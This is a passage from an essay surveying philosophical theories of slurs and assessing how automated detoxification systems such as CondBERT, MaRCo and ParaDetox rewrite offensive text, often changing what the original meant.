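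Bolinger's discussion of films shows how much can depend on such a signal. *42*, about the baseball player Jackie Robinson, contains 46 uses of the N-word, 30 of them in a scene that recreates Ben Chapman's heckling of Robinson. She reports wide agreement that softening the language would have sugar-coated history. Quentin Tarantino's *Django Unchained* has 110 uses, and many viewers doubted that it needed them. Bolinger explains the difference by arguing that the purpose of *42* left its makers little choice, so the slurs reveal Chapman's contempt and not theirs. A program that removed the slurs from the script would mainly protect Chapman's reputation.

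### A forbidden word

In 2013 the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that slurs offend because they are forbidden. According to this view, called prohibitionism, a slur conveys nothing that its neutral counterpart doesn't, and anyone who says or writes it offends by breaking the ban on it. This would explain why many people object to a slur even in quotation marks, since quoting a word still means saying or writing it.

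Prohibitionism makes rewriting look fairly easy. If the ban on a slur is the only problem, a system can replace the slur with any permitted word that has the same meaning, so a list of slurs and their neutral counterparts would be enough for most messages. Remarks about the slur itself would still need separate treatment.

Lepore has since abandoned the view. In *Inflammatory Language* he points out that many forbidden words aren't slurs. Religious believers have avoided God's name because it is sacred, and people once avoided the devil's name for fear of summoning him. In the 19th century the Russian Empire banned Ukrainian, Polish, Lithuanian and Belarusian, but the words of those languages didn't become slurs. He also thinks prohibitionism reverses cause and effect, since people forbid slurs because they are offensive.

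A prohibitionist could answer that it matters who wants the ban. If muggle-borns have asked people not to say "mudblood", then saying it shows disregard for them, whereas naming the devil shows disregard for nobody in particular. Bolinger reads Anderson and Lepore roughly this way. But then the offence comes from the speaker's disregard, and prohibitionism becomes close to her own theory. She thinks breaking a taboo is only slightly offensive by itself, as when a child tries out a swear word at the dinner table. That makes prohibitionism a more convincing explanation of the offence in an enthusiastic film fan's expletive than in a slur.

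Experiments on reported speech also count against prohibitionism. In *How bad is it to report a slur?*, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019) studied how offensive people find slurs and ordinary insults. People found reports of the form "Y said that X is a P" less offensive than the original statement, though not harmless. If the offence came only from a forbidden word appearing, the report should be just as offensive, because the word appears in both. A prohibitionist could say that some breaches are more serious than others, but would then have to explain why.

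The same study also found that slurs seemed more offensive than insults when the words appeared on their own. In a sentence such as "X is a P", slurs seemed less offensive than they had alone, and insults seemed more offensive. A simple ban on the word does not easily explain this either.

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024), in *Slurs in quarantine*, tested Italian slurs and insults in four kinds of sentence. With "mudblood", they would look like this:

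- Hermione is a mudblood.
- Draco said: "Hermione is a mudblood."
- Draco said that Hermione is "a mudblood".
- Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood.

All three kinds of report reduced the offensiveness, but none removed it. For slurs, but not for insults, people found the report without quotation marks more offensive than the full quotation. Bolinger's theory fits this result well, because without the marks readers can't tell whether the reporter is repeating Draco's word or has chosen it herself. An editor could therefore make the last sentence less offensive by quoting Draco directly, without removing the slur.

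### Associations with a word or a spelling

Lepore and Matthew Stone suggested in 2018 that slurs have a pejorative tone, meaning that they bring to mind an open-ended range of ugly associations from history, culture and psychology. "Mudblood" might remind one wizard of the old families who boast about their blood, and another of a particular afternoon at school. Replacing the word would preserve the claim but remove these associations. Nobody could restore them in plain words, because they can't be fully listed and they vary between readers.

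In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, a summary of their book, Una Stojnić and Lepore (2025) now argue that the associations belong to articulations, meaning particular spellings and pronunciations, rather than to the word itself. A slur in an unusual spelling may therefore not offend as it usually does, and an innocent word may offend because it looks or sounds like a slur.

Stojnić and Lepore use a denial test to argue that a slur's sting isn't part of its meaning. A speaker can't use a word and deny what it conveys by convention without sounding incoherent. "John stopped smoking, but he never used to smoke" makes no sense, and neither does "It lasted two weeks, but not a fortnight." It also sounds odd to complain angrily about "that goddamned dog" while cheerfully saying that one is pleased with the dog. But they find "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" coherent, though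 still offensive. They conclude that a speaker can deny any belief or feeling that a theorist assigns to the word without removing the sting.

Jeshion disagrees about how such sentences sound. She thinks that made-up slurs can mislead, so she put real ones back into the examples, and she found the professions of love incoherent as well as insincere. She compares them to what the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls figleaves, such as "I love Black people", which a speaker adds to cover up a racist remark. Her worry about made-up slurs is reasonable when a theory is tested on "mudblood", a word that few readers have ever heard anyone use in earnest.

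Hom has a different reply. He thinks people can use a slur competently without knowing everything it means, so a bigot could deny part of its meaning without noticing. This means the denial test works best against theories on which anyone who understands a slur must know what it conveys. The test doesn't count against the choice theories either, since a speaker who adds "no offence" has still chosen the word.

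Stojnić and Lepore's better evidence is that slurs for the same group differ in how offensive they are. Many content theories use one formula for every slur and change only the name of the group, so all slurs for women would have the same meaning, though some are much worse than others. People also argue about which is worst, and losing such an argument doesn't show ignorance of the language. Hom answers that a theory of meaning has to ignore some detail. That may be fair, but another theory then has to explain the differences, and Bolinger's account and the articulation account can both do so.

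### Offence inside quotation marks

Most kinds of meaning have no effect inside quotation marks. "'Ouch' means ouch" expresses no pain, and an English speaker who explains that "vous" means "vous" isn't being polite to anybody. But many people would object to "'Mudblood' has eight letters" if a real slur replaced "Mudblood". Stojnić and Lepore use the term "hyperprojection" for the way the offence survives negation, reported speech and even quotation, where the word is mentioned rather than used. When *The New York Times* published an essay by the linguist John McWhorter with the N-word spelled out, the editors added a warning and explained their decision to readers. The articulation account predicts such reactions, because quoting a word doesn't change its spelling.

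Hom tries to explain these cases while still holding that the offence comes from the word's content. He says that understanding a sentence means mentally sorting things according to its words. So to understand "Hermione is not a mudblood", a listener has to think of people as mudbloods or non-mudbloods, as a bigot would, and a decent listener finds that unpleasant.

This explanation works fairly well for the denial, but counting letters doesn't require sorting Hermione into any category. Hom therefore adds a second explanation, linguistic ventriloquism, by which he means saying something technically defensible in order to set off a slur's offensive content while keeping the ability to deny it. This is different from Nunberg's ventriloquism. Some speakers want to insult people this way, and others enjoy the thrill of saying a forbidden word. In 2018 Kendrick Lamar stopped a white fan who was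 singing the N-word on stage at his concert. Hom thinks such cases make listeners suspicious whatever the speaker intends, because racism is common enough that a malicious explanation is always available.

Suspicion of the speaker's motives probably explains much of the discomfort with a lecturer who quotes a slur more often than the lecture requires, but it explains less when nobody doubts those motives. Bolinger imagines a company memo that lists the slurs employees must not use. She finds the memo much less offensive than using the slurs, but still a little strange, since the company could have banned slurs without listing any. Her example and the Italian experiment both suggest that quotation removes much of the offence but not all of it. Stojnić and Lepore can explain the offence that remains, but they need to add something about context to explain the reduction, because a slur is spelled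 the same whether it is quoted or used.

### Innocent words and insulting characters

In 1999 an aide to the mayor of Washington, DC, described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that resembles the N-word. The words are unrelated in origin and meaning, but a Black colleague took offence and complained. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California told a class about the Mandarin word for "that", which speakers use as a filler, like "um". It sounds like the N-word, and some students said that hearing it had hurt them, although the professor had first introduced it as the Mandarin word for "that". Krispy Kreme withdrew an Australian advertisement in which doughnuts replaced the letter "o" in "congratulations", which made part of the word look like a slur.

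These cases are the main reason Stojnić and Lepore place the offence in articulations rather than words. People reacted to the sound or spelling alone, since nobody had used or quoted a slur whose meaning or prohibition could have offended them.

Hom points out that words that merely sound like slurs cause offence surprisingly seldom. "Chin" and "sink" resemble a slur for Chinese people, yet nobody minds them. Jeshion adds that outrage over words resembling slurs other than the N-word is very rare. She also sees no reason why one mechanism should explain both slurs and words that sound like them. A slur could derogate people through its meaning, while a word that sounds like one could upset them by reminding them of the slur. Hom also objects that the articulation account doesn't explain what is special about a slur's associations. "Bald" has unwelcome associations with ageing and lost looks,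 but it isn't a slur.

The sound-alikes show that a sound can cause offence without a slur, but not that sound makes a word a slur. Hom and Jeshion are also right that explaining offence is different from explaining derogation. In Jeshion's example, the target of a slur is a man who barely understands English. The sound of the word has no associations for him, but the speaker still seems to derogate him.

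Chinese writing gives the articulation account stronger support. The name of the Yao people has one pronunciation, but it can be written with a character containing a component that means "beast" or one containing a component that means "person". The spoken name is harmless, but the "beast" character is insulting. If a word stays the same however it is written, neither the word nor its meaning can explain the difference.

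However, the "beast" component has a meaning of its own that a reader can see. A writer who uses it has also passed over the "person" character, so Bolinger's account predicts the insult as well. In this case, at least, a program could remove the insult by correcting the spelling, without changing the sentence's claim or pronunciation. This would be a loss only to someone who wanted to preserve the insult.

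### Recognising the word

Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, agrees that the offence doesn't come from meaning, but she attributes it to the word itself. On her view, a slur is a word with a certain kind of history. Typically, outsiders gave a group the name while oppressing or dominating it, and people who approve of that treatment went on using it. The sound offends because listeners recognise the word, perhaps too quickly to notice that they are doing so.

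Antony illustrates the role of recognition with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A New York policeman stopped him for lighting his pipe on the way out of a subway station, and said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone. "Who do you think you are, Kant?" Morgenbesser replied. The policeman heard an obscenity and took him to the police station, where one of Morgenbesser's colleagues had to come and explain Kant's moral philosophy. Antony thinks the policeman might have laughed if he had realised the word was "Kant".

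She also imagines someone telling Hermione, "Draco called you a you-know-what." Hermione would probably be upset in much the same way as if she had heard the slur, although the person telling her never says it. In the opposite case, a speaker tries to say a slur but pronounces it so badly that his target doesn't understand. Stojnić and Lepore compare this to a punch that misses, which may make the target angry but doesn't hurt. Antony expects the target to be just as offended on learning what the speaker was trying to say.

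In another of Antony's examples, some white eight-year-olds at a Boston summer day camp where she worked shouted the N-word at her whenever they were angry, although she is white. She thinks they had mistaken it for an all-purpose insult. A program that replaced it with a neutral word for Black people would have turned their insult into a false and baffling claim that she was Black.

Antony's account fits these cases better than one based only on sounds. It also explains why a reclaimed slur can sound friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider, even if they pronounce it identically. But Stojnić and Lepore explain the Chinese characters better, since both forms represent the same word with the same history. Recognition seems to account for most of the offence, and sound and spelling for some of the rest.

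### Asterisks and code words

The simplest way to detoxify a slur is to replace some of its letters with asterisks. Lepore contrasts "You mudbl\*\*d" with "You the M-word". The second is a strange thing for Draco to yell, because it describes a slur instead of using one. Readers can still see what he called Hermione in "mudbl\*\*d", so Lepore treats it as the same word in an unusual spelling. No theory of slurs gives detoxification a better chance than the view that the sting belongs to the usual spelling. On that view, asterisks can remove the sting while preserving both the word and the claim. Replacing the slur with "muggle-born" could preserve the claim too, since Lepore allows that the two words may be synonyms.

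Even so, removing the offence could defeat the speaker's purpose while preserving the meaning. Stojnić and Lepore observe that people use the sting of a slur for artistic, political and teaching purposes as well as for insults. A novelist who wants readers to flinch at a character's language would lose that effect, even if every sentence in the book kept its meaning.

Censoring Draco's message as "Hermione is a mudbl\*\*d" may make it easier for a passer-by to look at, but Hermione will recognise the word at once. If Antony is right about "you-know-what", it may hurt her nearly as much as the full spelling. On the choice theories, the asterisks do have one advantage over "muggle-born", because they show that Draco chose the slur, which the neutral word would conceal.

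A message can also derogate people without containing any offensive spelling. Hom's example is "Monday", which some racists use as a code word for the N-word. The two words sound nothing alike, and people who don't know the code won't notice anything offensive. Stojnić and Lepore could reply that "Monday" has acquired ugly associations among people who do know the code. But it acquired them because those people know which word it replaces, which is more or less Antony's point.

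Bolinger describes a polite racist who carefully avoids slurs while saying openly that he approves of persecuting a group. She thinks this can be more offensive than using a slur, because a slur leaves some doubt about how extreme the speaker's attitude is, and his open approval removes that doubt.

Suppose that someone uses "Mondays" as a code word for Black people and writes, "There were too many Mondays at the beach." A program that looks for offensive words will leave the sentence alone, and the racist message will reach its intended readers. A cleverer program might recognise the code and substitute a neutral term, giving "There were too many Black people at the beach." Far more readers will find the new sentence offensive, even though every word in it is acceptable.

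## Whether a neutral word can stand in for a slur

Most of the rewrites so far have replaced "mudblood" with "muggle-born", on the assumption that it is the right word. The novels supply that word. Real slurs have less obvious substitutes, although most philosophers assume that each has a neutral counterpart that applies to exactly the same people. Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, thinks nearly the whole field is wrong about this.

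Foster uses the name "just-add-bad" for the underlying idea that slurs follow a general recipe: start with the meaning of the neutral word and add something derogatory. Theorists disagree about what to add. Williamson adds the implication that Germans are cruel, and Kent Bach adds a side comment that the people in question are contemptible for being what they are. Hom and May deny that a slur and its counterpart apply to the same people, but they follow a recipe too, since their formula condemns people for being muggle-born. If there is such a recipe, anyone who knows what "muggle-born" means and that "mudblood" is its derogatory counterpart knows enough to use the slur.

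A program that replaces a slur with its neutral counterpart assumes that the slur combines a neutral word with a bad part, so that removing the bad part leaves the neutral word. If Williamson is right, the replacement preserves Draco's claim perfectly. If Hom is right, it preserves the claim badly, because the bad part was something Draco asserted. And if slurs aren't built this way at all, there may be no neutral word left over.

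### Chick flicks and romantic comedies

The terms "chick flick" and "romantic comedy" are clearly related, and films like *Pretty Woman* fit both, but each applies to some films that the other doesn't. Many disappointed fans called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*, which put women in the leading roles, a chick flick, but presumably nobody called it a romantic comedy. Some people count *Silver Linings Playbook* as a romantic comedy but not as a chick flick.

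Foster collected dozens of similar remarks, mostly from Twitter. One user calls another a baby-boomer but not a boomer, while someone else calls a 37-year-old politician a boomer. Another wonders why Senator Cory Booker tells so many dad jokes when he isn't a dad. People use slurs in the same two ways. Some say that a person is gay or Chinese but that the slur doesn't apply to him. Others apply a slur to people outside the group, as in a tweet that applies a slur for Chinese people to Vietnamese people.

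The way people respond to corrections provides subtler evidence. Suppose Ann calls the new *Ghostbusters* a chick flick, and Ben objects that it's an action film, not a romantic comedy. Ann can answer, "Whatever, it's still a chick flick." She sounds stubborn but makes sense. If she had called it a romantic comedy, "Whatever, it's still a romantic comedy" would be bizarre, because she would be accepting Ben's correction and denying it at the same time. If the two terms applied to exactly the same films, both answers should sound equally odd. Foster finds the same difference with slurs. In Foster's example, a father calls his bisexual daughter by a slur for lesbians and doesn't care when his wife points out that she isn't a lesbian.

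Foster concludes that the words in such a pair overlap. People associate them with many of the same stereotypes, so they expect the words to apply to mostly the same things, and in conversation they ignore the exceptions until someone brings one up. That is why Ben's objection is natural even though Ann can dismiss it. A weaker version of the proposal requires only that people who use the words believe they overlap. This version is compatible with Hom's and Neufeld's view that slurs apply to nobody, just as "witch" applies to nobody outside fiction.

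Camp had used bets to argue for something closer to the usual assumption. If two pure-blood fanatics bet on how many mudbloods are in a railway carriage, they should be able to settle the bet by counting the muggle-borns. Foster thinks real bigots would argue about who counted, as two friends might if they bet on the number of chick flicks in a DVD collection. Camp's prediction seems better for "mudblood", but that may be because the novel it comes from ties the word neatly to parentage.

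According to Foster, philosophers went wrong by concentrating on slurs that strangers yell in the street, where membership of the group is the whole reason for the attack. Ordinary bigots make exceptions, such as a muggle-born colleague who is "one of the good ones", and these exceptions help them think of themselves as fair. This seems true to life. The argument is weakest where it moves from boomers and dad jokes to ethnic slurs, a step Foster treats as the default assumption and doesn't claim to have proved. A collection of tweets also shows that people talk this way, but not how often.

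### Slurs with no counterpart, or the wrong one

Croom (2015), in *The semantics of slurs*, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence: two stand-up routines, an article on "guido", a slur for Italian-Americans also applied to people of doubtful Italian ancestry, and a memoir of growing up in a South Boston housing project. In the memoir, the neighbours say that the few Black families in the project are "just black" and that the N-word doesn't apply to them. But the white children from the project count as targets of the word when they go to a better part of town.

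Croom argues that a slur is associated with a list of features, none of them essential, which people rank differently in different situations. Belonging to the group usually ranks near the top. He therefore calls the neutral word a "conceptual anchor", meaning the default description that helps people work out whom the slur typically applies to. If he is right, a program that swaps in the neutral word keeps only group membership, and sometimes the target doesn't belong to the group. Damirjian (2021), in *Rethinking Slurs*, similarly argues that slurs have "referential flexibility", since the range of people they apply to is much less stable than that of a neutral word.

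Some slurs seem to have no neutral counterpart. Ashwell (2016) discusses words such as "sissy" and "sl\*t" in *Gendered Slurs*. "Woman" is far too broad to replace "sl\*t". "Promiscuous woman" is closer, but it isn't neutral, because it assumes that there is a proper number of partners for a woman to have. As Falbo points out, one could reply that a counterpart only has to be less offensive than the slur, which "promiscuous woman" probably is. That may rescue the philosophical assumption that slurs have neutral counterparts, but a rewriter who used the phrase would still be repeating the accusation in more polite words.

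Falbo also mentions "hillbilly", which "Southerner" is too general to replace, and a slur that covers Italians, Spaniards and Portuguese. To replace that slur, a program would have to find out where the target's family came from, which the speaker may not have known or cared about.

### What the speaker could have said instead

Bolinger and Nunberg explain a slur's offence by comparing the slur with its neutral counterpart. Falbo's main objection is that even if every slur has a perfect counterpart, the counterpart is often not what the speaker would otherwise have said. For example, two friends in a pub are talking about Barack Obama at the end of his presidency. One asks what he is doing now, and the other answers, "That n— is on vacation." "That African American is on vacation" would be a very strange answer, and it would still cause some offence by bringing up Obama's race for no reason.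 The obvious alternatives are "he" and "Obama".

When a stranger yells a slur at a gay couple holding hands, even a name or pronoun can't stand in for the slur, because his alternative was to keep quiet, not to yell "Hey, gay men!"

Bolinger could probably explain the pub example by comparing the slur with names as well as neutral group words, since someone who uses a slur instead of "Obama" reveals at least as much as someone who uses it instead of "African American". The street example is harder for her to explain, because much of the offence seems to come from accosting two strangers at all. Both examples count against automatically replacing a slur with the neutral group word, because the pub sentence becomes awkward and remains mildly offensive, while the street remark still harasses the strangers, only in different words.

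### A defence of the neutral counterpart

Diaz Legaspe, in *Normalizing Slurs and Out-Group Slurs*, accepts that slurs sometimes apply to only part of a group, but thinks this happens for two different reasons. Words like "sl\*t" always apply to only some women, because people use them to punish women who break the rules for their sex. She calls these normalizing slurs. Their link with the neutral word is looser, but anyone the slur applies to is still a woman, and any woman could become a target if others decided she had misbehaved. This also explains why women who have never been called the word still have reason to object to it.

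According to Diaz Legaspe, ethnic slurs normally apply to the whole group, and the exceptions occur when speakers give the word their own meaning. In a 1996 routine, the comedian Chris Rock said that he loved Black people but hated the people he called by the N-word, whom he described as lazy, ignorant and criminal. Diaz Legaspe thinks he was using the word only for those who fitted his idea of the stereotype. Such private meanings can cause confusion because people pick up different parts of a stereotype. She imagines a grandmother who uses the slur to warn her grandson not to be like "those" people. He thinks she means rude and violent people, so he is polite and peaceful but does nothing all day. His grandmother, who had laziness in mind, then tells him he is exactly like them.

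When a speaker applies a slur to someone outside the group it targets, Diaz Legaspe treats this as a mistake about either the word or the person, unless the speaker means it figuratively. Foster doubts that figurative speech explains much. A man who says "Jack's a girl" because Jack cries a lot knows he is speaking figuratively, but Foster, who grew up around people who used slurs, finds it wildly implausible that they thought of their own remarks as figurative. Another suggestion is that "She's a lesbian, but not a d—" works like "He's a novelist, but he's not a *novelist*", which means that he isn't a good one. But the remark about the novelist only makes sense with extra stress on the second "novelist", which the remark with the slur doesn't need. The suggestion also can't explain why people apply the slur to women who aren't lesbians.

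In *Generic View of Gendered Slurs and the Subset Argument*, Valtonen (2022) offers a single defence for both kinds of slur. He thinks that a slur's meaning includes a generic, a generalisation like "dogs bark" that remains true although some dogs don't. A slur could then keep its neutral counterpart and still allow exceptions.

Diaz Legaspe is convincing about Rock, because his joke depends on the audience noticing that he uses the word in an unusual way. She is less convincing about the South Boston neighbours. She allows that a whole community can share a non-standard version of a slur, but if everyone on the estate uses the same version, it is hard to see why that isn't what the word means there. In any case, her defence doesn't help a rewriting program much, because the program has to deal with whichever version the sender used, and she agrees that the neutral word doesn't match all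 of them.

### Three sentences to try the swap on

Replacing the slur in Draco's statement "Hermione is a mudblood" gives "Hermione is muggle-born", which is fluent and true. If the two words apply to the same people and the insult isn't part of the claim, the rewrite preserves the claim. But if Foster is right, Draco may have meant that Hermione is one of the bad ones, and the rewrite replaces that accusation with something her friends would happily say about her. Someone who reads only the rewrite can't tell whether it preserved his claim.

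Suppose that Draco's father says of a colleague, "He's muggle-born, but he's not a mudblood." Replacing the slur with the neutral word gives "He's muggle-born, but he's not muggle-born", which is a contradiction. Foster would take the original literally, Diaz Legaspe would say that Draco's father has his own version of the word, and on Hom and May's view the second half is true of everybody and so fails to single the colleague out, but none of them can defend the rewrite. Falbo has a companion example in which the speaker adds the slur to the neutral word. "Not only is she muggle-born, she's a total mudblood too" would become "Not only is she muggle-born, she's totally muggle-born too."

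Finally, Draco calls Ron a mudblood for making friends with Hermione, although he knows that Ron's family is as pure-blooded as his own. Replacing the slur with the neutral word gives "Ron is muggle-born," which is false and not what Draco meant. The same kind of swap would misreport what the eight-year-olds meant when they shouted the N-word at Antony. But if Draco had used the same words because he mistakenly believed that Ron was muggle-born, the rewrite would report his claim correctly.

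The contradiction is the least dangerous of these results, since a program could check its output for self-contradictory sentences. The invented fact about Ron is more dangerous because it reads like ordinary information.

### Other things a rewriter could do

Judging by Falbo's pub example, a name or a pronoun can sometimes replace a slur. "That mudblood is on holiday" becomes "She's on holiday", which keeps the news and loses only the contempt and the irrelevant fact of her birth. This doesn't work when the slur is what the speaker is saying about someone. Replacing the slur in "Hermione is a mudblood" with her name gives "Hermione is Hermione", which is inoffensive, but Draco could hardly recognise it as his message.

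Another option is to spell out what the speaker seems to mean. Mr Malfoy's remark could become "He's muggle-born, but he isn't like the rest of them." That removes the contradiction and, on Foster's reading, preserves the claim fairly well, but it also keeps the insult to other muggle-borns. Draco's remark about Ron might become "Ron spends too much time with muggle-borns." This is a good guess, but it attributes to Draco a specific complaint he didn't write.

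A placeholder, as in "Hermione is a [slur for muggle-borns]", avoids guessing and shows which group Draco insulted and that he chose a slur. It works in all three sentences, since "He's muggle-born, but he's not a [slur for muggle-borns]" is clumsy but makes sense, and the version about Ron adds no claim about his parents. However, the placeholder reads as an editor's note inside somebody else's sentence, and Hermione still learns what Draco called her.

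When a message is only a slur yelled at a stranger, the best rewrite is probably to delete it. Deleting it adds nothing false, and the message had little to preserve besides the attack.

### What the theories allow

The table below applies to a plain statement such as "Hermione is a mudblood". It covers only rewrites that appear as the sender's own words and neither offend nor derogate anyone, which rules out the placeholder. The act in question is insulting people for belonging to a group.

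| What explains the slur | Claim kept? | Attitude kept? | Act kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false description (Hom), an imaginary inner nature (Neufeld) or rules of inference (Dummett, Brandom, Muehlebach) | No | No | No |
| An implicature (Williamson), a presupposition (Schlenker), contempt (Jeshion) or a perspective (Camp) | Yes | No | No |
| An expressed feeling (Potts) | Yes | Its strength only | No |
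| The choice of the ruder word (Bolinger) or of another group's word (Nunberg) | Yes | No | No |
| A taboo (Anderson and Lepore), associations (Lepore and Stone), spelling and sound (Stojnić and Lepore) or the word's history (Antony) | Yes | Yes, as the word's meaning includes none | No |
| Overlapping stereotypes (Foster, Croom) | Sometimes | Foster leaves this open; Croom: no | No |
| Rules about how a group should behave (Ashwell) | No | No | No |
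| Two kinds of slur (Diaz Legaspe) | Ethnic slurs: yes; gendered slurs: in part | Left open | No |

Some of the theories in the table are compatible. Foster's proposal is mainly about whom a slur applies to, so it can be combined with several explanations of the offence. Jeshion also points out that a theory can use more than one mechanism, for example one for the insult in a slur and another for the discomfort of hearing somebody quote it. Under a combined theory, a rewrite can keep only what every part of the theory allows.

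The last column is the same on every theory, almost by definition, because if Draco was insulting muggle-borns, a sentence that insults nobody doesn't do what he did. On every theory, the simple swap also fails for Mr Malfoy's remark about his colleague, and when Draco knowingly misapplies the word to Ron, it adds a claim he didn't make.

The claim in the plain statement survives according to most of the philosophers in the table, but not according to Hom, Neufeld, Ashwell or the inferentialists. For Foster and Croom, it depends on what the speaker had in mind. The attitude survives only if the offence comes from the word itself and not from anything the word conveys or the speaker signals by choosing it. Even then, readers might have inferred contempt from Draco's willingness to write the slur, and the rewrite removes that evidence. A few asterisks can remove the offence and leave Draco's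 word in place only if Stojnić and Lepore are right about spelling.

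## How detoxification systems rewrite a message

Each detoxification system uses a practical procedure, rather than a theory of slurs, to find the offensive words and decide what to write instead. That procedure largely determines what happens to the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues ran the complaint "your types of examples are idiotic" through four systems that together cover the main approaches used before chatbots.

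| System | Procedure | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes swear words and insults | "your types of examples are." |
| CondBERT | Hides toxic words and fills the gaps | "your types of examples are very interesting." |
| ParaGeDi | Paraphrases the whole sentence, steering away from toxic wording | "Your types of examples are weird." |
| BART trained on *ParaDetox* | Imitates rewrites written by people | "Your types of examples are not good." |

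The last rewrite is the closest, though "not good" is much milder than "idiotic". CondBERT turned the complaint into a compliment, and anyone who read only its version would have no reason to suspect this.

### Deleting words

Deletion works well when the offensive word only adds emphasis. Taking the expletive out of "planet earth is f\*cking crazy" leaves "planet earth is crazy", which is also what a human editor wrote. Deletion fails when the offensive word is the main point of the sentence. For example, "Hermione is a mudblood" would become "Hermione is a". A reader can at least see that something is missing, and the program hasn't added anything to the message.

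The quality of the list matters too. El Attar and colleagues used lists for 15 languages, with 133 expressions for Hindi and 141,000 for Russian. The sizes differ because of which lists were available, not because of how people swear. A few very common swear words accounted for most of the matches.

Word lists are still used, but now often as part of a language model's instructions. In El Attar and colleagues' system, a program looks up a message's words in the list and tells the model which ones to remove. Given "You nazi a\*shole, how is that IP banning working out for you?", the system finds "nazi" and "a\*shole" and produces "How is that IP banning working out for you?" The rewrite keeps the question but drops "nazi", which the writer may have meant as an accusation that the other person was abusing the power to ban people.

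When GPT-4.1-mini was given a list of the offensive words in a message, its rewrites scored higher for similarity to the original but lower for removing toxicity. Such a list probably encourages a model to leave everything else alone, including insults it omits. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), which includes human comparisons of rewrites, recommends monitoring these systems for correcting too much as well as too little.

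### Masking and refilling

CondBERT, from 2021, used a simple classifier to give each word a toxicity weight. It hid the most toxic words and used BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, to fill the gaps. But "your types of examples are ___" gives little clue that the writer disapproved, so "very interesting" fits as well as "idiotic". CondBERT's additional controls, meant to protect the content, didn't help here.

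Researchers later looked for better ways to find the offensive words. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest change to a message that would flip a toxicity classifier's label. If f is the classifier, x the original and c(x, z) the size of the change from x to z, the rewrite is the z with the smallest c(x, z) for which f(z) ≠ f(x). In their example, the program first changed "f\*\*k" to "hell" and "you" to "they". The second change made the sentence about different people, so a further step went back over the edits to find a version closer to the original.

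This definition is neat, but it relies on the classifier to identify what is wrong with a message. If the classifier flags a harmless word, the smallest change may be to remove that word. If it misses a code word such as "Monday", the definition requires no change.

### How MaRCo finds and replaces words

In *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted to catch offensive remarks that contain no swear words. Their example is "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person", which implies that other ways of talking hold people back.

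MaRCo used three copies of BART, a language model trained to repair damaged text. The base model stayed as it was. The expert received further training on a million non-toxic comments from news sites, and the anti-expert on 100,000 openly toxic ones. MaRCo then identified places where the expert's and anti-expert's predictions differed.

It hid each word of the sentence in turn and had both models estimate how likely every word in the vocabulary was to fill the gap. If P⁺ is the expert's set of probabilities and P⁻ is the anti-expert's, their disagreement at word *i* is

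dᵢ = ½ D(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ D(P⁻‖P⁺),

where D(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log(A(x)/B(x)), summed over every word x in the vocabulary. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two models expect exactly the same words. (Hallinan and colleagues call dᵢ the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a simpler relative of it.) MaRCo divided each dᵢ by the average for the sentence and masked every word that scored above 1.2.

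In "Just talk like a ___ person", the anti-expert presumably gives more weight to racial terms and insults than the expert does, so the score is high and MaRCo masks "white". MaRCo hides the word while scoring it, so the score depends only on the surrounding words, and "polite" could be masked in the same position. MaRCo therefore needed a second step that could put a harmless word back.

In that step, the base model received the original sentence, while the expert and anti-expert received the masked version. Each gave a raw score, called a logit, to every word that might come next. MaRCo combined them as

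P(next word) = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities that add up to one. The base model pulls towards copying the original, the expert's score is added, and the anti-expert's is subtracted. For a collection of everyday slights, Hallinan and colleagues set α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to 4.25, so avoiding what the toxic model would write counted for almost three times as much as following the non-toxic one.

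Here is how the masked word might come out, with invented scores for just two candidates and leaving out a further adjustment to the base model:

| Candidate | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 + 3 − 17 = −6 |
| good | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 + 4.5 − 10.625 = −3.125 |

The base model gives "white" a high probability because the word is in the original sentence. But the anti-expert also gives "white" a high probability, which counts heavily against it. "Good" ends up with a probability of about 95%, which produces the rewrite Hallinan and colleagues report: "You'll be fine! Just talk like a good person."

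They write that this removes the racial bias and preserves the non-toxic meaning. The new sentence keeps the reassurance but changes the advice from how to sound to how to be good, which also suggests that the listener currently talks like a bad person. The original advice was to sound white, so it is hard to say what its non-toxic part was.

Several of MaRCo's other rewrites changed the claim more obviously:

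- "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around" lost the word "black" and became a complaint about crowding.
- "Your brother is such a girl!" became "Your brother is such a great guy!"
- "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" became "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong."
- "No fats no fems", a phrase from dating profiles, became "no fats no additives", which belongs on a food label.

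On average, people judged MaRCo's version less toxic about twice as often as its rivals' versions. But they were choosing the less toxic rewrite, so a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject, such as food additives, could still score very well. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meanings are difficult to separate, and that mistakes risk playing down what marginalised groups say.

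Language models that rewrite whole sentences have largely replaced mask-and-refill systems. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses an anti-expert, a small toxic model, but now to clean the text used to train language models. Its system prompts a model to rewrite each toxic passage, steers it away from the words the anti-expert would choose, and picks the best of several attempts.

### Learning from pairs of sentences

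A system can avoid some of these mistakes by learning from rewrites that people have made. It needs thousands of toxic sentences paired with polite versions, and such pairs rarely occur naturally. To make *ParaDetox*, Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They divided the work of producing the pairs into three tasks for paid crowdworkers.

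1. Workers rewrote a sentence "so that it does not sound offensive and its meaning stays the same". They could also answer that they couldn't rewrite it.
2. Other workers saw both versions and answered the question "Do these sentences mean the same?"
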